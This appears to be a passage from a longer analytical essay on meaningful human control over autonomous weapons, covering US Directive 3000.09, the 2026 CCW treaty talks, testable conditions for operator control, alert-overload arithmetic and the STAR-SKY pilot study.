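The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group argued from two cases that it thought most people would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. If the second case is also unacceptable, requiring a person somewhere in the process is not enough. "Meaningful" stands for whatever else that person needs. Governments can easily support the phrase because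 it doesn't specify what that is, but this also makes it very hard for evaluators to test.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known account of the idea in 2018. They adapted a theory of free will in which people control what they do if their actions respond to reasons and are truly their own. For a system of people and machines, they set two conditions:

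- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

The machine-only team at the air base fails the tracking condition when the electrician's tag has a flat battery. The base has good reason not to treat him as an intruder, but that reason no longer affects what the robot does. The team also fails the tracing condition if the engineer who wrote the rule has left and the guards never learned that it depends on the tag.

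On this account, having a person at the console is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A well-designed system might respond to the right reasons for hours without anyone touching it, and an operator who approves every shot without understanding it adds no control. But both conditions come in degrees, and the account has no threshold for either, so evaluators still need something they can count.

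### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy uses this wording and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive also applies to autonomous functions on remotely operated weapons, such as a turret that tracks a target by itself while a distant soldier fires.

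The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats explained at the UN in 2018 that the right level of judgment can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. They also said that judgment does not require manual control, because a commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. This fits air defence well, since nobody can steer an interceptor by hand. But the sentence sets a requirement for designers, and a console that lets a rested operator judge one target properly could meet it even if the same operator would have no time to judge ten.

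The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. The safeguards are more specific than the general standard. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, lists several: weapons must work as intended, operate only within a limited area, allow people to stop them, and withstand enemy attempts to manipulate them.

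A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also calls for an annual review to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 safeguards may already have changed.

Gallego worried that a hurried revision would increase the risk of friendly fire, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to turn an ally against American bases. His first question to the Pentagon covered recommendations from decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. That scope is sensible because a person who fires on bad advice from software can still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

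Congress and the Pentagon are also arguing about where the limits should come from. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then put heavy pressure on the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

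### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In October 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair a committee at the convention's review conference, proposed that the member states negotiate a treaty text by 2028. That month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

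The review conference met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead draft "an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

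Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, traces how the draft changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

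The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is most of the CCW's members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the number is almost irrelevant there. Supporters could seek a treaty elsewhere, probably without the United States and Russia.

Even if states agree on a treaty, it might not cover systems whose operators are overloaded. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A system in which a person approves each shot falls outside that definition, however little time the person has. Unless the drafters specify what human control must involve in practice, an armed force could comply simply by adding an approval button.

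### Four conditions that evaluators can test

To have real influence over a shot, an operator needs enough time and information to judge it, some spare mental capacity, and an effective way to refuse it. Evaluators can measure each of these with methods that armed forces already use.

| Condition | Measurement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Seconds between the alert and the last moment when a person can stop the shot, compared with the seconds the person needs | The guard has four seconds and needs ten |
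| Enough information | Correct answers about the target, and about faults in the system, when evaluators freeze the screen | The crew does not know that its identification equipment has failed |
| Spare mental capacity | Workload, or response to a secondary task, at the busiest moment | The guard no longer hears the radio |
| A working power to refuse | Share of planted wrong recommendations that the person refuses, and share of refusals that stop the weapon | The abort command arrives after the hit |

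Averages are misleading for all four conditions. If a guard needs six seconds for a typical alert but more than twelve for one alert in ten, a twelve-second window is too short for those alerts. They are probably also the strange or ambiguous cases the base wanted a person for. The conditions also have to hold at the same moment. Having plenty of time at midnight and good information at noon doesn't help a guard during an attack at dusk.

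The power to refuse is the hardest condition to test, because the number of refusals alone is little evidence of whether a guard is exercising judgment. Suppose the program makes 200 recommendations, and evaluators have made 20 of them wrong. One guard refuses 14 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 180 correct ones. Another refuses every tenth recommendation without looking, which amounts to 2 of the wrong ones and 18 of the correct ones. Their totals, 23 and 20, are almost the same, although only the first guard is exercising judgment.

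Social pressure also must not keep operators from refusing. Soldiers in the US Army's surveys asked for a kill switch, but a switch is of little use to a junior operator who expects a reprimand for every attacker she lets through. Evaluators could have an officer urge the operator to fire during some of the planted errors and check whether operators refuse less often.

These four conditions are better understood as a minimum for meaningful control than as a full account of it. An operator who meets all four could still knowingly fire on someone she has no right to attack. If any one is missing, the operator's approval is not reliable evidence that a person judged the shot.

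### Ten alerts a minute

If one person has to approve every shot and the program sends ten alerts a minute, she has six seconds for each. If finding the alert on the screen and pressing the button take two seconds, she has four left to look and think.

Six seconds is the most she can have, because it assumes that the alerts arrive evenly and that she does nothing else. Suppose she needs exactly five seconds for each, which seems to fit. She would be busy 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, of the time. If the alerts arrive at random, queues form even though she is fast enough on average, and a standard formula gives the mean wait before she can look at a new alert:

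wait = (0.83 × 5) ÷ (2 × (1 − 0.83)) = 12.5 seconds

With the unrounded share, 5 ÷ 6, the formula shows that a typical alert would take 17.5 seconds from arrival to decision, although she spends only five seconds on it. If the target arrives in fifteen seconds, she will often be too late.

If she needs ten seconds for each alert, she can handle only six a minute, and four more join the queue every minute. After five minutes, twenty are waiting, and the last will wait 200 seconds. To keep up, she has to spend less time on each alert than she needs, or leave some undecided.

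Adding a second approver only partly relieves the workload. Ten alerts a minute, at ten seconds each, create 100 seconds of work per minute. Two people who share this work equally are each busy 83 percent of the time, and three are each busy 56 percent. These figures exclude the time they spend working out who has which alert.

The base could also group the alerts. If the ten drones fly in two formations, the guard can make two decisions of thirty seconds each, which may be enough time to check the flight schedule. But a friendly drone that strays into a hostile formation will then be shot down with it. Raising the program's threshold to send fewer alerts has a similar drawback, because the program then filters out objects without the guard knowing about them.

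### Approval in name only

Critics of such arrangements argue that an overloaded approver has control in name only. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* quotes Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, on operators who have stopped paying attention: "You have the illusion of human judgment." Hawley makes the same point when he says that a poorly trained Patriot crew amounts to a fully automated system.

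Scharre's examples show that people can lose control when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, frozen airspeed indicators caused the autopilot to disengage, and a crew that had been monitoring it suddenly had to fly before they were ready. The pilots could not work out what had happened, and one of them held the stick back until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. In a fatal Tesla crash, the car did not brake for a white truck against a bright sky and gave no sign that the driver needed to take over. The driver, who was used to trusting the system, did not brake either.

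Igor Cherepinsky, who ran the autonomous helicopter programme at the manufacturer Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers hand control back to a person when they do not know how to solve a problem, even if that person may have "zero chance of success". A nominal human check can therefore be worse than none. A commander who believes that someone is checking each target may not limit the area in which the weapon fires. After an accident, the blame falls on an operator who could not have prevented it.

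Defenders of approval can reply that a hasty check still catches gross errors. Six seconds may be enough to see that a supposed missile is over the base's own runway. Under management by consent, the system also does not fire on targets the approver never gets to, which protects any friendly aircraft among them. If she refuses three of every ten wrong recommendations, she still has some control, though it is weak.

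Measurement can therefore settle part of the dispute. If the share of planted errors that operators refuse falls from 70 percent at two alerts a minute to 5 percent at ten, the critics are right at the higher rate but not at the lower one. The base would then know the highest alert rate at which its approval rule still works. Whatever the result, someone who approves every alert unread may still be the only person an inquiry can find to blame, which is the critics' other point.

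### Control set in advance

A second school holds that people can exercise control before the attack starts. A commander decides what kinds of target the weapon may engage, where and for how long, and the weapon then acts within those limits. The Red Cross has proposed such limits since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also allows for this kind of control, since a system can respond to human reasons by following rules people set earlier.

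This view suits missile defence. Nobody can judge each warhead in a salvo, but a commander can decide calmly in advance that anything falling towards the base at several times the speed of sound is a threat. The target is a machine, and few harmless objects behave like a missile.

Limiting how long a weapon stays in automatic mode can greatly reduce the danger to friendly aircraft. Suppose twelve of them cross the defended area at random times each day. A weapon left in automatic mode all day could misidentify any of them. If the crew uses that mode for only ten minutes, the chance that a friendly aircraft crosses during that time is about one in twelve. The odds are worse in a real war because friendly jets often return just as the enemy retaliates, as they did on the night the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two of them.

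The main objection is that such limits work only if the system labels its targets correctly, which Patriot did not do before it shot down the F/A-18. Commanders also cannot foresee every situation, so a rule that seemed sensible when they set it may be wrong if a damaged airliner later descends steeply towards the runway.

The best reply is that some limits do not depend on the machine's labels. If friendly pilots know that a block of airspace is closed, they can stay out of it even if the radar would misidentify them. People can also keep control on a slower timescale by reviewing the limits every hour and switching the weapon off when the situation changes. The four conditions then apply to the commander who makes those decisions rather than to an operator who watches each shot. She has to know how the weapon will behave. Evaluators can check this by describing twenty situations to her,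 asking whether the weapon would fire in each, and then running them in a simulator. If she is wrong about five, she has not set the limits she thinks she has.

Limits set in advance are much weaker for weapons that fire at people. A falling warhead is dangerous regardless of anyone's intent, but a man at the fence may be an attacker, an electrician or a soldier trying to surrender, and limits on target type, area and duration are not enough to distinguish between them.

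### When the person makes more mistakes

A third argument is that human involvement may add to the harm if it makes the team less accurate. In the pooled experiments, when AI alone was more accurate than people alone, combining the two was on average less accurate than using the AI alone. If the same holds for air defence, requiring human approval could lead to more deaths among the people the defence is meant to protect.

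Total accuracy is a poor guide to harm because mistaking an attacking drone for a friendly aircraft harms different people than the opposite mistake. Suppose the radar shows 100 attacking drones and 900 friendly aircraft.

| Result | Program alone | Program with an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers missed, out of 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Friendly aircraft fired on, out of 900 | 9 | 3 |
| All mistakes | 14 | 18 |

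The approver saves six friendly aircraft but lets through ten more drones, a net increase of four mistakes. She still reduces harm if losing a friendly aircraft is at least 1.7 times as bad as letting a drone through. Most commanders would probably accept that trade if the aircraft were crewed jets and the drones were small, but would refuse it if each drone were a missile aimed at a barracks. The argument against human approval is strongest where the person makes both kinds of mistake more common, for instance by confusing similar tracks under pressure.

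Opponents can also question whether the machine is really more accurate. Its accuracy was measured in situations that testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. A software fault can affect every ship in a fleet at once, whereas tired operators tend to make different mistakes at different times. Some also hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. This objection is serious for a machine that guards a fence, but hardly applies to one that intercepts incoming missiles.

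Supporters of the third argument can reasonably answer the doubts about accuracy by running the trial and including the machine-only team that military tests usually leave out. If the trial shows that the person lowers protection on every measure, the base can remove that approval step and still keep human control. It can give the person a decision they make well, such as when to turn on the automatic mode.

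### STAR-SKY

Some researchers want to build control into the tests. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how control should move between a pilot and an AI system. The researchers come from the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force's laboratory.

Each pilot flies a simulated Rafale fighter. Within a limited time, the pilot has to strike several ground targets, refuel in the air, stay out of forbidden airspace, avoid missiles and use information from a drone. Each pilot flies the mission six times, twice in each of three arrangements. In the first, the pilot has no assistance. In the second, the pilot can switch on a simple autopilot that holds altitude and heading. In the third, an AI system recommends that it take over the flying, and the pilot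 accepts or rejects this.

| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time, in minutes | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Perceived complexity of the situation, out of 20 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

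Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced workload. Missed strikes fell by 25 percentage points, but 21 of those had already come with the ordinary autopilot. The rise in alertness, by contrast, came almost entirely with the AI recommendations, which counts against the worry that a pilot with more help pays less attention.

The data are too limited to establish either result. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. Nearly all the averages are close to multiples of an eighth, which would fit eight flights per arrangement, or four pilots each flying every arrangement twice. With three targets per flight, the difference between 12.5 and 8.3 percent would then be one missed strike out of 24. The order of the flights also favoured the AI. The paper lists them as unassisted, autopilot, AI, and then the same again, so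 on average the pilots had already flown the almost identical mission two more times when they used the AI than when they flew unassisted.

The pilot study partly tests meaningful control. It records workload and the pilots' own view of the situation, and its design gives them a real option to refuse recommendations. But the paper does not report how often they refused, how long they took or whether they were right. A pilot who accepted every recommendation at once would get the same score as one who considered each of them. Paul and colleagues suggest recording the percentage of takeovers in future, which would fill part of this gap. The takeovers concerned altitude and heading, and none tested whether a pilot would refuse an unjustified attack. The mission was a strike, so the study is only indirectly relevant to protection.

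For future systems, the paper recommends giving the AI fast physical tasks and standard procedures, while people continue to set the goals, weigh competing values and interpret the situation. However, the AI is also supposed to combine the sensor data into the picture that people interpret. The crew that shot down the British Tornado also interpreted the situation themselves, but they worked from a picture that already showed the aircraft as a missile.

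### Who authorises the shift

In the tested version of STAR-SKY, the pilot authorises each transfer of control. The paper also describes an automatic mode, which the pilot study did not test, in which the AI takes over when preset criteria are met. If time is very short, the AI may bypass the pilot's choice. In that case, whoever wrote the criteria authorised the transfer, perhaps months earlier, and the pilot may not know exactly what the criteria are.

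The criteria could include the operator's condition. Adaptive allocation already moves tasks when performance drops, and Samso Pericon (2026), in *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, proposes adding brain activity, gaze and other body signals. Software would estimate the operator's workload and simplify the display, or recommend that someone else take a task. Samso Pericon says such data should never directly authorise lethal action. If signals conflict or look manipulated, the system should stop adapting and return control only after the operator confirms. The paper presents a design and a list of tests but reports no data.

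The word "directly" leaves a gap. Suppose the software detects that the guard is overloaded and switches the air defences from management by consent, where the system fires only if she approves, to management by exception, where it fires unless she objects. No sensor has approved a shot, but because of a measurement the system will now fire if she says nothing, just when she is least likely to speak.

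It would also do so on weak evidence. In the robot-swarm trial, about 3 percent of the estimates showed the commanders overloaded. At that rate, if a sensor detected 90 percent of overloads and wrongly reported one in 10 percent of normal periods, 78 percent of its reports would be false. An enemy could also trigger it by creating enough alarms to overwhelm the guard. Samso Pericon calls such attacks "cognitive denial of service" and recommends checking the signals against one another and against the operator's behaviour. These checks would help against forged signals, but not against real overload caused by the enemy.

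It is safer to treat the decision to fire separately from the tasks that support it. Software could reasonably take over radio traffic or routine patrols when an operator's measured workload is high, since a wrong transfer of those tasks is mostly a nuisance. A named person needs to approve any change in who decides to fire. This could be a second officer who is not overloaded, or a commander who has approved the change in advance for a specific event, such as more than a certain number of incoming missiles. The commander can be asked afterwards why she chose that number, but no one can give such an explanation if a heart monitor triggers the change.

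Samso Pericon also wants evaluators to compare the full system with conventional displays and with simpler ways of measuring workload, and to drop the brain sensors if they add nothing. The proposed tests would measure how often the system adapts mistakenly and the quality of the operator's overrides. Few evaluations of existing weapons measure override quality.

### What military tests leave out

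Armed forces already collect much of the data on time and workload, but far less on whether people notice and stop a machine's mistakes.

| Condition | What tests often record | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a team takes to fire or produce a plan | How long the operator has to judge each target at the busiest moment |
| Information | General situation awareness | Whether the operator knows that a sensor, link or label is wrong |
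| Spare capacity | Workload ratings, sometimes body signals | Workload of everyone involved, and alertness late in a quiet shift |
| Power to refuse | Whether the procedure includes human approval | How many wrong recommendations people refuse, and whether the weapon stops in time |

Neither the Army's Patriot tests before 2003 nor the published results of the Air Force's planning sprints show how often people caught the software's errors. Rebensky and colleagues came closer to measuring this by counting the participants who left wrong labels uncorrected.

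Planting errors in a simulator is easy, but testing one crew gives an evaluator little information. If the crew refuses 16 of 20 wrong recommendations, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Testing ten crews with the same average would give a much better estimate for the force as a whole, but the average could hide a serious problem. It would still be 80 percent if eight crews refused every wrong recommendation and the other two approved them all, and a commander needs to know which two crews those are.
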